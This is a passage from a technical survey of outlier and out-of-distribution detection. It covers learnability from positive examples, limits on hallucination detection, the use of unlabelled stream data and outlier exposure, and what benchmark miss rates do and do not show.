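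A class has a proper learner exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension. If the condition holds, the learner picks a set from the list at random, so it accepts any given outlier with probability at most η, and the finite VC dimension limits the false alarms. To show that the condition is necessary, suppose the inliers are uniform on a finite set S and all the outliers are at a single point x outside the closure of S. Some member of the class contains S and excludes x, so a successful learner must rarely return a set that contains x. The inlier sample has the same distribution whichever x it is, so this must hold for every such x, and the sets the learner returns must be spread out as the condition requires.

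Some classes need the random choice. Consider the class of all sets {1, a} with a at least 2, and suppose every inlier equals 1. A deterministic learner always sees the same sample and returns the same set, so it misses every outlier if they all equal the a it chose. If the learner instead uses nine coin flips to pick a from 512 values, the probability that it misses more than 5% of outliers is below 4%. The class that refuted Natarajan's conjecture doesn't need a random choice, because a deterministic learner can use the number of 1s in the sample, which varies from one sample to the next, as its third number.

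### A question the axioms leave open

Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (November 2026) showed in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that the standard axioms of mathematics do not always determine whether a proper learner can learn a class without randomness. These axioms are called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). A statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms, assuming they are consistent, neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, that every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the set of all real numbers.

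The class is built from a very large set A and a list of extra points b₁, b₂ and so on, called markers. It contains every single-point set and, for each j, the set A together with bⱼ. If the sample contains several different points of A, the target must be A plus one marker, but the sample may not include that marker. A proper learner must return a set in the class, so it either returns a single point, which rejects most of the inliers, or guesses a marker. A randomised learner can draw the marker at random, but a deterministic one has to compute it from the sample without choosing any marker too often.

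Whether the learner can do this depends on the size of A. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can label each point of A with a different real number, choose a threshold that leaves enough sample points on either side, and compute the marker from the threshold and the number of points below it. That number varies with the sample, so no single marker is likely to be chosen. If A is vastly larger, the Erdős–Rado theorem, which GPT-6-Pro suggested for the proof, shows that for every deterministic rule and sample size, A has an infinite subset on which the rule always returns the same marker or always returns a single point. The rule fails when the inliers are drawn from that subset.

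The theorem uses a set A of a particular infinite size, and ZFC does not settle whether there are more real numbers than elements of A. The class has a deterministic learner in models of ZFC where there are more real numbers, but not in models where there aren't, so deciding whether it has one requires a further axiom. It also follows that no quantity of the same kind as the VC dimension, where finitely many points and sets prove each lower bound, can determine in general which classes have a deterministic proper learner.

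The result has almost no bearing on practical detection. It concerns whether a suitable rule exists at all, including rules that no computer could carry out. For any input space that can be listed, even an infinite one, Ben-David and colleagues prove within ZFC that a class is learnable exactly when it meets the two conditions for randomised learners and contains the closure of each point that belongs to one of its members. This covers every digital format, since each has finitely many possible inputs. A developer with a random number generator can learn the troublesome class in any case, and one who is free to return any region can return the closure, A.

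### Smooth distributions

The half-plane proof put every outlier on one point of a circle. Lee and colleagues rule out such cases with a reference distribution R from which the developer can draw samples. Let D be the distribution of all deployment inputs, inliers and outliers together. They assume that every set S satisfies

D(S) ≤ (1/σ) · R(S)^(1/q)

for known numbers σ, at most 1, and q, at least 1. With σ = 1/2 and q = 1, no kind of input is more than twice as common in deployment as in the reference sample. Fang and colleagues had required the density to have a lower limit as well. Lee and colleagues drop it, so R may also cover regions where neither inliers nor outliers ever occur.

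Under this assumption every class of finite VC dimension V is learnable, including half-planes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about

(V + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

inliers and as many reference samples. For half-planes at 5% and 5% with σ = 1/2, that is roughly 10,000 of each if q = 1 and 15 million if q = 2.

The algorithm starts with a minimum-volume rule that uses R to measure volume. Among the sets in the class that contain nearly all the inliers, it selects the one that accepts the fewest reference samples. A single pass can select the wrong set. Suppose 30% of the reference samples lie to the left of the inliers, where no real input occurs, and 10% lie to the right, among the outliers. The target half-plane excludes only the right side. A half-plane that excludes only the left side accepts fewer reference samples, so the algorithm selects it and misses every outlier. Lee and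 colleagues therefore repeat the step, counting only the reference samples in the region still accepted, and return the intersection of the selected sets. In the example, the second pass removes the right side.

Smoothness limits the number of passes. Take q = 1, and suppose that outliers in the accepted region still make up more than a share ε of all inputs. By the smoothness assumption, these outliers lie where R has probability at least σε. The target would exclude that part, so the next pass removes a region with at least that much probability under R. After at most 1/(σε) passes, or 40 in the example, the remaining outliers make up at most a share ε of all inputs. This limit gets around the earlier impossibility because polygons with at most 40 sides have finite VC dimension, unlike polygons with any number of sides.

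The guarantee depends on a good choice of R, and a developer cannot tell from inliers alone whether R covers the outliers. For the skin classifier, random pixel values would give a σ close to zero, and a large, varied collection of photographs would do better. If one of ten candidates is suitable, an equal mixture of all ten also works, with a σ ten times smaller when q = 1. Unlabelled inputs from deployment, covered in the next section, would be the ideal reference, with σ = q = 1.

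### Identification in the limit

An older line of work sets no fixed sample size and requires only that the learner eventually settle on the right answer. E. Mark Gold introduced it in 1967 as a model of learning a language from correct sentences. A language here is a set of strings. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, and an adversary picks one as the target and presents its strings one at a time. The adversary may choose the order and repeat strings, but must eventually show every string in the language. After each string, the learner guesses the target. It identifies the target in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on, though it may never know that this point has come.

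Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. If the target is the multiples of 6, the number 6 eventually appears, and the guess never changes after that.

If the candidates are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers, no learner can identify every one of them. The adversary shows 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} could be the target. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and continues in the same way. Over time the adversary presents every positive whole number, but the learner keeps guessing finite sets.

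In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a collection is identifiable exactly when every language in it has a telltale set. This is a finite set of the language's strings that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of the language. Few collections meet this condition. For the multiples of 6, {6} is a telltale set. The set of all whole numbers has no telltale set in the second collection, because any finite set of numbers is contained in {1, 2, …, n} for some n.

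### Hallucinations and correct examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to fluent falsehoods from language models. The target language K is the set of all true statements, and G is the set of statements the language model can produce. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether a given statement is in G. It must decide whether G contains anything outside K, and it succeeds if its answer is correct from some point on.

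They prove that such a detector exists for a collection of candidate languages exactly when the collection is identifiable in the limit. If a learner can identify K, the detector runs that learner and checks a growing list of statements for any that belong to G but not to the learner's current guess. For the converse, suppose a detector exists. At each step the learner discards every candidate that lacks a string it has seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were a model's output, and discards those the detector flags as containing falsehoods. The first test eventually removes any given candidate that lacks part of K, and the second removes any that contains strings outside K. The learner guesses the first remaining candidate in the list, so its guess is eventually correct.

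Few collections are identifiable, so detection from correct examples alone is impossible for most of them, including the second collection above. Let G be the set of all whole numbers. The adversary shows new numbers until the detector reports no hallucination, then repeats the last number until the detector reports one, and keeps alternating. The detector must change its verdict each time, because the target might be the set of all whole numbers or the finite set shown so far. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as another impossible case. The smallest-number rule identifies that collection, so by their own theorem a detector for it exists.

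The impossibility result is about judging all of a language model's possible outputs together, where one false statement among millions counts as hallucination. It does not rule out useful checks on individual answers. Judging a single statement is even trivial in the limit, since a detector can label it false until it appears among the correct examples. This detector accepts only its training inliers, so at any given time it rejects every true statement it has not yet seen. The theoretical model also leaves out prompts and statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Karbasi and colleagues expect that including them would make detection even harder.

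Detection becomes possible for every collection that can be listed if the adversary must show every possible statement, labelled true or false. The detector reports no hallucination until the adversary shows a statement in G labelled false. Any falsehood the model can produce eventually appears with its label, but nothing limits how long this takes, and the detector's verdict is wrong until then.

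## What unlabelled data and sample outliers add

A deployed detector receives inputs that its developer did not have before deployment, and the developer can store them. These inputs are unlabelled, but some are real outliers from the actual Q, so they provide some of the information about the miss rate that inliers lack. A sample of known outliers provides more, but only about outliers of the same kind.

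### What the flagged share reveals

The developer can count how many inputs the detector rejects. This flagged share mixes detected outliers with false alarms:

flagged share = π · detection rate + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate

Suppose calibration has set the false-alarm rate at 5% and the detector flags 12% of a month's skin photographs. Rearranging gives

π · (detection rate − 0.05) = 0.07

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and the month's data fit all of them equally well.

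| Outlier share π | Detection rate | Missed outliers, as a share of all inputs | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 100% | 0% | 61% |
| 20% | 40% | 12% | 67% |
| 50% | 19% | 40.5% | 79% |
| 100% | 12% | 88% | 100% |

If the inliers haven't changed, the count implies that at least 7.4% of the photographs are outliers and at least 61% of the alarms are correct. But it doesn't show whether the detector catches every outlier or misses most of them. Counting again at a second threshold doesn't settle this, because it adds a second unknown, the detection rate at that threshold, along with a second equation.

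### Classifying inliers against the unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled inputs can still lead to a better detector, even when π is unknown. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, start from the density of the unlabelled stream, which is (1 − π) · p(x) + π · q(x). Dividing by the inlier density gives

stream density / inlier density = (1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x)

If π is above zero, this ratio rises exactly when q(x)/p(x) rises. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector for telling the stream from the inliers is therefore also the best for telling outliers from inliers at the same false-alarm rate. The developer can train an ordinary classifier with the inliers as one class and the unlabelled inputs as the other, and look for the acceptance region that contains the fewest unlabelled inputs while excluding at most 5% of inliers.

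This handles the stuck sensor from the earlier example, whose readings lie so close to the inlier average that a density threshold accepts them. If the stuck sensor's readings make up 10% of the stream, 9.2% of the stream's readings fall within 0.063 of zero, compared with 5% of inliers. A classifier can learn from this excess to reject readings in that band.

In ordinary two-class problems, unlabelled data typically improves the error bounds only slightly, if at all. In outlier detection, Blanchard and colleagues show that it lets the learner approach the best detector in a family of finite VC dimension, whatever the outlier distribution. The guarantee weakens as outliers become rarer. If the learned region accepts one percentage point more of the stream than the best region at the same false-alarm rate, its miss rate is 1/π points higher, where π is the proportion of outliers in the stream.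 That is 5 points at π = 20% and 77 points at π = 1.3%.

When π = 0, the stream contains only inliers, so the classifier has to separate two identical distributions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing a small proportion of uniformly distributed artificial points into the stream. If there are no real outliers, these points push the classifier towards a density threshold, and the method falls back on the old assumption that outliers are uniform. If there are many real outliers, the artificial points have little effect.

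Finding the best detector doesn't reveal its miss rate, because that still depends on π. Any region gives a lower bound:

π ≥ 1 − (share of stream accepted) / (share of inliers accepted)

In the example this is 1 − 0.88/0.95, or 7.4%, the first row of the table. Trying many regions can raise the bound, and with enough data it approaches the smallest π that could explain the difference between the stream and the inliers. That is the true π if the outlier distribution has no inlier-like component. Outliers from N(3, 1) meet this condition because their density relative to the inlier density approaches zero far to the left of zero. Outliers from N(0, 2²) have at least half the inlier density everywhere, so half of them could be counted as inliers, and the bound levels off at half the true π.

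Blanchard and colleagues prove that, unless the input space is finite, no method can compute a useful upper bound on the proportion of outliers that is valid for all distributions. For example, outliers might follow the inlier distribution except that they never land in one region, which holds a billionth of the inliers. A stream made up entirely of such outliers would look the same as a stream of inliers in any sample of realistic size. A developer can therefore become confident that outliers are present but can never rule them out.

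### An upper bound on the outlier share

Someone who knows the application may be able to supply the missing bound. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, consider a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples, where scientists may have a reasonable idea of how many specimens belong to unfamiliar species. If π is known, the flagged-share identity gives the detection rate at every threshold:

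detection rate = (flagged share − (1 − π) · false-alarm rate) / π

The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which this calculated rate reaches a target such as 95%. The target holds for any score, and a poor score only produces more false alarms. Calibration on inliers does the reverse, fixing the false alarm rate so that a poor score misses more outliers.

Sampling errors in the two shares are divided by π, so small outlier shares require a lot of data. For the true detection rate to fall at most ε short of the target with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

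n > ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · ((2 − π)/(επ))²

inliers and as many unlabelled inputs. With ε and δ both at 5%, that means about 71,000 of each at π = 20%, 315,000 at 10% and 20 million at 1.3%. The formula is pessimistic. In simulations with 10,000 of each and a target of 98%, the average detection rate was 97.5% at π = 10% and 93% at π = 1%.

An upper bound on π can replace the exact value. Suppose the scientists are sure that π is at most 20%. With 12% flagged and 5% false alarms, the formula gives a detection rate of 40%. If π is really 10%, the detection rate is 75%, so using the upper bound underestimates it. The estimate is conservative in this way only if the detector flags outliers at least as often as inliers at every threshold. Unlike most assumptions about outliers, a developer can check this one, up to sampling error, because it fails exactly when the flagged share is below the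 false-alarm rate at some threshold.

A loose upper bound on π can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated π by up to one percentage point on six benchmark data sets, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. The theorem of Blanchard and colleagues rules out a method that estimates a tight upper bound from the data for all distributions. An expert can instead bound π by inspecting a random sample of inputs by hand. If the expert looks at 300 and finds no outliers, π is below 1% with 95% confidence.

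The guarantee also assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution Q as those in the stream, although their share may change. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for an insect survey but inappropriate where an adversary chooses the outliers.

### When the inliers change too

All these calculations use the false-alarm rate from calibration. If the inliers have changed since then, that rate is also unknown, and the detector could flag 12% of the data even if it contains no outliers.

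Balachandran measured false-alarm rates across 96 combinations of encoder and data set, covering images, text and documents. Detectors calibrated on training inliers for a 10% false-alarm rate rejected 19.4% of test inliers, while those calibrated on held-out test inliers rejected 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift, a change in the variance of the features between training and test data. Some of the gap may arise simply because a network's features often behave differently on the images it was trained on. In CIFAR-10, for example, the training and test images are a random split of one collection, so the inliers themselves did not change.

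Some detectors try to keep up by learning from the stream. One type stores the most unusual-looking inputs in a bank of presumed outliers and gives new inputs a higher score if they resemble the bank. It adds a fixed fraction of every batch, so a batch without outliers puts inliers into the bank. Similar inliers then look more unusual, and the detector adds more of them. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning. Over more than four million additions, when a share ρ of the bank consisted of inliers, the share of inliers among new additions was about

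0.05 + 0.945 · ρ

The two shares are equal at ρ = 0.91, so the bank drifts towards a state in which nine tenths of its "outliers" are inliers, and the measured share did exceed 90%. In streams where outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs, the bank lowered the detector's average AUROC by 0.163. The risk was greatest at the lowest outlier shares, because they produce the most batches containing only inliers.

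The remedy is to admit an input to the bank only if it has a very small conformal p-value against a fixed set of inliers, so that the bank's contents never influence what enters it. This kept the share of inliers in the bank at or below 11.1% in the main experiments, but adding the bank's score did not improve detection at the same false-alarm rate.

To correct the drifted threshold, Balachandran proposes a calibration method called CDC, which sets the threshold on the unlabelled stream. It again relies on an upper bound on π, this time to limit false alarms. Suppose the target is 10% false alarms and π is at most 20%. CDC flags the most unusual 8% of the stream, less a margin for sampling error. Even if every flagged input were an inlier, inliers make up at least 80% of the stream, so the detector would reject at most 10% of them.

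The user can set the bound by policy or let CDC estimate it from p-values. Half of all inliers should have a p-value above 0.5, so if only 45% of the stream does, CDC estimates that 10% of the stream is outliers. Outliers that look ordinary make this estimate too low, while drift that makes inliers look unusual makes it too high. The guarantee holds only if drift raises the estimate at least as much as ordinary-looking outliers lower it, and users cannot confirm this from unlabelled data. In 1,695 test runs with substantial drift, CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. Its median detection rate was about two thirds of what a correctly placed threshold achieved.

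Some loss is unavoidable because drift and outliers can produce identical streams, as in the earlier example where a detector could catch at most 69% of the outliers. In general, a rule that keeps false alarms at or below a under drift can guarantee a detection rate of no more than

a / (π + a · (1 − π))

With a = 10%, this is 92% at π = 1% and 53% at π = 10%. The limit applies to outliers that look just like the most unusual inliers. The outliers in the experiments were easier to detect, so part of CDC's loss comes from its safety margins.

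### Filtering outliers from "wild" data

Another approach picks probable outliers out of the unlabelled ("wild") inputs and uses them to train a detector. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) first trains a classifier on labelled inliers and computes the average gradient of its loss on them with respect to the network's weights. It then computes a gradient for every wild input, using the classifier's predicted label, and takes the median of each coordinate across these gradients. It repeatedly removes the inputs whose removal brings this median closest to the inlier average, then trains a binary detector with the removed inputs as outliers.

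The theory behind the filter mainly assumes that gradients have thin, normal-like tails, that the average outlier gradient lies far from the average inlier gradient, and that π is at most one half. Ignoring terms that shrink with more data or wider separation, the filter then discards at most a share π/(1 − π) of the inliers and keeps at most a share (1 − π)/(2π) of the outliers. Both bounds are below 100% only when π is between 1/3 and 1/2. At π = 40% they are 67% and 75%, but at π = 1.3% the second is 3,800%, which guarantees nothing. The bounds also apply to an ideal filter that takes too much computation to run, and the algorithm only approximates it.

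The measured results are much better than the bounds. With CIFAR-100 as inliers, the average miss rate at 5% false alarms was 5.4%, compared with 6.7% for an earlier method that also uses wild data and 46.4% for the best contrastive method trained on inliers alone. However, half of the wild data in these tests were outliers, drawn from the same data set as the test outliers. Abbas and colleagues also chose the filter's settings to maximise detection performance, which requires labelled outliers. They report that the method still beat its competitors in a separate experiment with test outliers of a different kind.

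### Training on a sample of outliers

Developers can also collect outliers themselves. In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, the developer trains the classifier on both labelled inliers and a large collection of other images. For those other images, the loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. At test time, an input counts as an outlier if the network has low confidence in the class it predicts.

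Several other methods use such a collection, and Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each would compute with perfect training. Let r(x) be the density of the training outliers. As with artificial outliers, a binary classifier trained to separate them from inliers ranks inputs by p(x)/r(x). Two scores detect equally well on every pair of distributions exactly when they rank all inputs in the same order. By this test, four other approaches are equivalent to the binary classifier:

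- the likelihood ratio between a model of the inliers and a model of the training outliers
- the density of the inliers, when r is uniform
- an extra "background" class for outliers, with its probability as the score
- energy-based detection, which trains a function of the network's outputs to differ between inliers and outliers.

Outlier exposure itself is not equivalent. Write s(x) for the probability that x is an inlier, m(x) for the probability of its most likely class if it is one, and K for the number of classes. The ideal network's confidence is

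s(x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

In the skin classifier with K = 8, a photograph that is certainly an inlier but equally likely to show either of two diseases has a confidence of 0.5. A photograph that clearly resembles one disease but has a 57% chance of being an outlier has the same confidence. The score therefore mixes up the two questions from the first section, whether an input is an outlier and whether the classifier is unsure of its label.

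This mixing can only hurt detection if deployment outliers follow r, but it can help if they don't, because it makes the classifier's uncertainty depend less on the choice of r. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained detectors on CIFAR-10, using OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, as the outliers. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate. The binary classifier shares its network with an ordinary classifier.

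| Test outliers | No outliers in training | Binary classifier | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (held-out) | 63.7% | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 53.9% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 77.5% | 54.1% |

Training on outliers nearly eliminated misses on OpenImages and on faces. On CIFAR-100, the binary classifier did worse than a network trained without outliers. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise which collection an image came from. This would explain the last two rows, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images.

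### How far a few outliers go

Outlier exposure usually uses tens of thousands of images or more, but sometimes far fewer are enough. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as the inliers and the other 29 as test outliers. The best earlier method, which trained on inliers alone, had an average AUROC of 0.916. An ordinary classifier beat it with about 256 random photographs as training outliers, none from the test classes, and reached 0.977 with the full collection.

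Even a single well-chosen outlier can help. On ten of the classes, Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and the worst single training outlier. For a method that also pulls inliers towards a common centre, the best gave an AUROC of 0.793 and the worst 0.392, which is below chance. Their search scored each candidate on the test outliers, so a developer without those outliers could not choose this way.

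The benefit of training outliers depends on whether they resemble the ones to be detected. When the inliers covered many classes rather than one, the detectors needed more training outliers. On photographs of manufactured parts, where the outliers are small defects in screws or bottles, adding more random photographs made little difference. With the full collection of random photographs, the AUROC was about 0.70, while a method built on pretrained features scored about 0.99.

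Liznerski and colleagues also tested a method that uses no training images for the task. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, to compare each picture with the phrases "a photo of a" plus the class name and "a photo of something". This gave an AUROC of 0.999 on the 30 ImageNet classes and 0.590 on handwritten digits. CLIP had learned from the captioned images what else a photograph might show, but this helped little with digits.

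### Which outliers the miss rate covers

A developer who has a sample of outliers can hold some back from training and measure the fraction the detector accepts. That fraction estimates the miss rate for new outliers from the same source, subject to ordinary sampling error. For the binary classifier above, 0.04% is a good estimate of its miss rate on OpenImages.

The estimate applies to other outliers only under an assumption about how they relate to the sample. If no kind of input is more than c times as common among deployment outliers as in the sample, the miss rate in deployment is at most c times the measured rate, or 0.4% for c = 10. This assumption is the smoothness condition that Lee and colleagues use for learning from positive examples, applied to the outliers alone. On CIFAR-100 the same classifier missed 77.5%, about 1,900 times the rate on OpenImages, so c must be at least about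 1,900 there, which could not have been learned from the inliers or the sample.

If deployment outliers are a mixture of kinds that the developer has tested, the miss rate is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If the weights are unknown, the miss rate can be anywhere between the lowest and highest of those rates, which are 0.04% and 77.5% for the five kinds in the table.

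The most direct sample comes from the deployment stream. In the opening example, the detector flagged 12% of the photographs, which was consistent with both perfect detection and a detection rate of 40%. If an expert labels 100 randomly chosen photographs that the detector accepted, they will find no outliers in the first case and about 14 in the second. Those labels show the miss rate for that month's outliers, but not for a disease that first appears in the clinic a year later.

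## What benchmark scores show about the miss rate

Developers who have no labelled inputs from deployment usually get a miss rate from a benchmark. The benchmark's designers pick one data set as the inliers and several others as the outliers. Every test image is then labelled as an inlier or an outlier, so anyone can measure the fraction of outliers that a detector accepts. This fraction is a sound estimate of the miss rate for the data sets the designers picked.

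### One evaluation, step by step

Li and colleagues ran such a test on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The inliers were ImageNet photographs. For near outliers, which resemble the inliers, they used ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from a larger ImageNet collection that show none of the 1,000 classes. For far outliers, they used Textures, a set of pictures of surface patterns. They also used iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals.

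The simplest score for the test is the probability the network gives to its most likely class, with a low probability counting as unusual. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of the inlier test images (for example, the ImageNet validation images) pass. The tester then runs each outlier set through the same network and measures the share that passes, called the FPR95. For ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 77.4% on ImageNet-OOD, 70.3% on iNaturalist and 66.2% on Textures, while for a detector that ignored its input it would be 95%.

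The tester also computes the AUROC from the same scores. An FPR95 of 77.4% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.21 to 0.96, because the FPR95 fixes only one point on the ROC curve.

The sampling error in these figures is small. With 5,000 outlier images, a miss rate of 66% has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 percentage points. Miss rates differ by up to 11 points across the three outlier sets, and testing on more photographs of textures would not help predict the miss rate on plants.

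### Rankings that change with the outliers

The choice of outliers can also change which detector performs better. The table compares the highest class probability with the largest logit. A logit is the network's raw output for a class before it converts the outputs to probabilities. ConvNeXt V2-L is a newer and larger convolutional network. All figures are miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, from Li and colleagues.

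| Network | Score | ImageNet-OOD | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Highest probability | 77.4% | 70.3% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Largest logit | 80.4% | 70.0% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | Highest probability | 69.6% | 62.7% | 55.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | Largest logit | 71.0% | 62.4% | 46.8% |

On both networks, the largest logit does worse than the largest probability on the near outliers, about the same on iNaturalist and much better on textures, so the ranking depends on which outliers a benchmark includes. It also depends on the network. With the largest DINOv2 model, the logit has a lower miss rate on ImageNet-OOD too, at 44.8% against 56.2% for the probability.

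Tajwar and colleagues had reported this kind of inconsistency in 2021, in *No True State-of-the-Art? OOD Detection Methods Are Inconsistent Across Datasets*. The largest recent test is *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), which compared 22 detectors on 376 trained networks. The inliers came from four image collections with between 10 and 200 classes, and each collection was paired with eight outlier sets. Most of the networks were VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch. The others were ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers that were pretrained on a large collection and then fine-tuned.

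The outlier sets were sorted into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the inliers in CLIP's feature space. The grouping depends on both the distance measure and the inlier set. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, house numbers were the farthest set when whole distributions were compared, but only moderately far from the individual classes, so they were placed in the mid group. With TinyImageNet as inliers, house numbers were the only far set.

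On VGG-13, scores based on the size of the logits did best on near outliers. On mid and far outliers, the best scores used the angle between an input's features and the class weights, or the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change to the length of the feature vector. A far outlier with unusually long features gets large logits, so it looks like an inlier, but length doesn't affect the angle. On the transformers, the angle score lost much of its advantage, and a score based on the size of the network's gradients did well throughout.

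The results also depended on the training method. ConfidNet trains an extra module to estimate the probability the network gives to the correct class, and Deep Gamblers lets the network abstain. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and ordinary inference, ConfidNet networks gave the best result on four of the eight outlier sets and Deep Gamblers networks on the other four. Averaging 50 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, made the best result worse on seven of the eight sets, but with TinyImageNet as inliers it improved the best result on all eight.

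The reversals are frequent, but their average cost is modest. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier measure performance by AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It is the share of all inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, averaged over every threshold from accepting nothing to accepting everything. Their outlier tests leave out inliers that the classifier mislabels, so every wrong acceptance is an outlier. With π as the share of outliers in the test set, this gives

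AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π) · (1 − AUROC)

The best single detector, used for every case, trailed the best detector for each case by 2.08 thousandths on near outliers, 3.56 on mid and 2.57 on far. If half the test inputs are outliers, 0.01 of AUROC corresponds to 2.5 thousandths, so the gaps correspond to an AUROC about 0.008 to 0.014 lower. Only someone who has already seen the outliers can know which detector is best for each case, so the gaps measure how much performance is lost by not knowing them, at least for the eight sets tested.

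Claros Olivares and Brockmeier report that a 2026 study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and eight outlier sets and found that none was best overall. They also cite a medical benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, in which detectors that work well on everyday photographs often failed on tissue slides, endoscopy images and brain scans.

### Do these detectors answer the right question?

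Li and colleagues argue that changing the scores or the benchmarks will not solve the problem. A detector built on a classifier's features tests whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and one built on its confidence tests whether the classifier is uncertain about the class. Either result can differ from whether the input came from another distribution, and when it does, the detector makes errors that more inliers will not remove. Earlier sections described their experiments on features, including one in which a small network could not tell dogs from cats.

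In their experiments, confidence was too low on some inliers and too high on some outliers. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. The networks were less confident about these inliers than about others, and confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident that pictures of dogs showed trucks as it was about real trucks.

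Miss rates were also high on text. BART, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right on 96.3% of test pairs from its training collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of those pairs, confidence scores missed 95% to 96% of pairs from a collection based on image captions, which is no better than chance. They missed 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from Wikipedia questions. The caption pairs are a debatable case, though, because they pose the same task with the same three labels, and a user might prefer that the model answer them.

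Li and colleagues also tried several remedies. Adding the feature score to the confidence score helped on textures but gave no clear gain on the other two outlier sets. They trained a network on two classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets, but the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in altered or lower-quality images fell by more than 10%.

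This objection applies to every detector trained only on inliers. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that probability depends on the outlier density q, so no method can estimate it from inliers alone. Every inlier-only detector must use a substitute, and the useful comparison is how often each substitute is right about the outliers a user expects.

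By that standard the substitutes can be useful, and they have improved. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. Across 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately also tended to detect outliers better. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest-logit score missed 80.4% of outliers with ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model. Even the lower miss rate is far too high for a detector used in a clinic. The linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained with both inliers and outliers did better than any of the standard scores.

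Claros Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use measurements on inliers, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster, to predict which detectors would do best. The predictions carried over between similar convolutional networks but failed on pretrained ImageNet networks. Even the successful predictions relied on outliers indirectly, because the researchers had used earlier outlier tests to learn which measurements go with which top-performing detectors.

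### How outlier information enters an inlier-only method

Most detectors have settings that the training data does not determine, such as the number of neighbours to count or the number of feature directions to keep. A developer can test several values on a validation set of outliers and keep the best. The chosen setting then depends on those outliers, even though the developer can truthfully say that the method was trained on inliers alone.

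Even a choice between two rules can greatly affect the miss rate. In the earlier example with normally distributed inliers, validation outliers from N(3, 1) would lead the developer to choose the detector that rejects only high values. If the outliers in deployment come from N(−3, 1), that detector misses almost all of them.

A result tuned this way is a fair estimate for a user who expects the same kind of outliers, but it is misleading as evidence about inlier-only detection, particularly if the validation and test outliers come from the same collection. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier avoided tuning on outliers by choosing every setting on held-out inliers, according to how well the score separated correct from incorrect classifications. However, this tunes the detector to catch the classifier's mistakes, which is a related but different task.

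Pretraining can also expose a network to outlier classes, though less visibly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the best-performing transformers and ConvNeXt networks had already been exposed to the outlier classes because they were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher than that of other networks with nearly the same accuracy on inliers. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check whether their transformers' pretraining data overlapped with their outliers.

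Researchers can also tune to a benchmark collectively. If they drop methods that do badly on a few standard outlier sets and publish those that do well, the published methods will suit those sets even if each paper chose its settings on inliers. Developers can limit this effect by choosing settings on some families of outliers and reporting results on others. Researchers can also check older methods on new outlier sets.

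### Machine-written text as the inlier class

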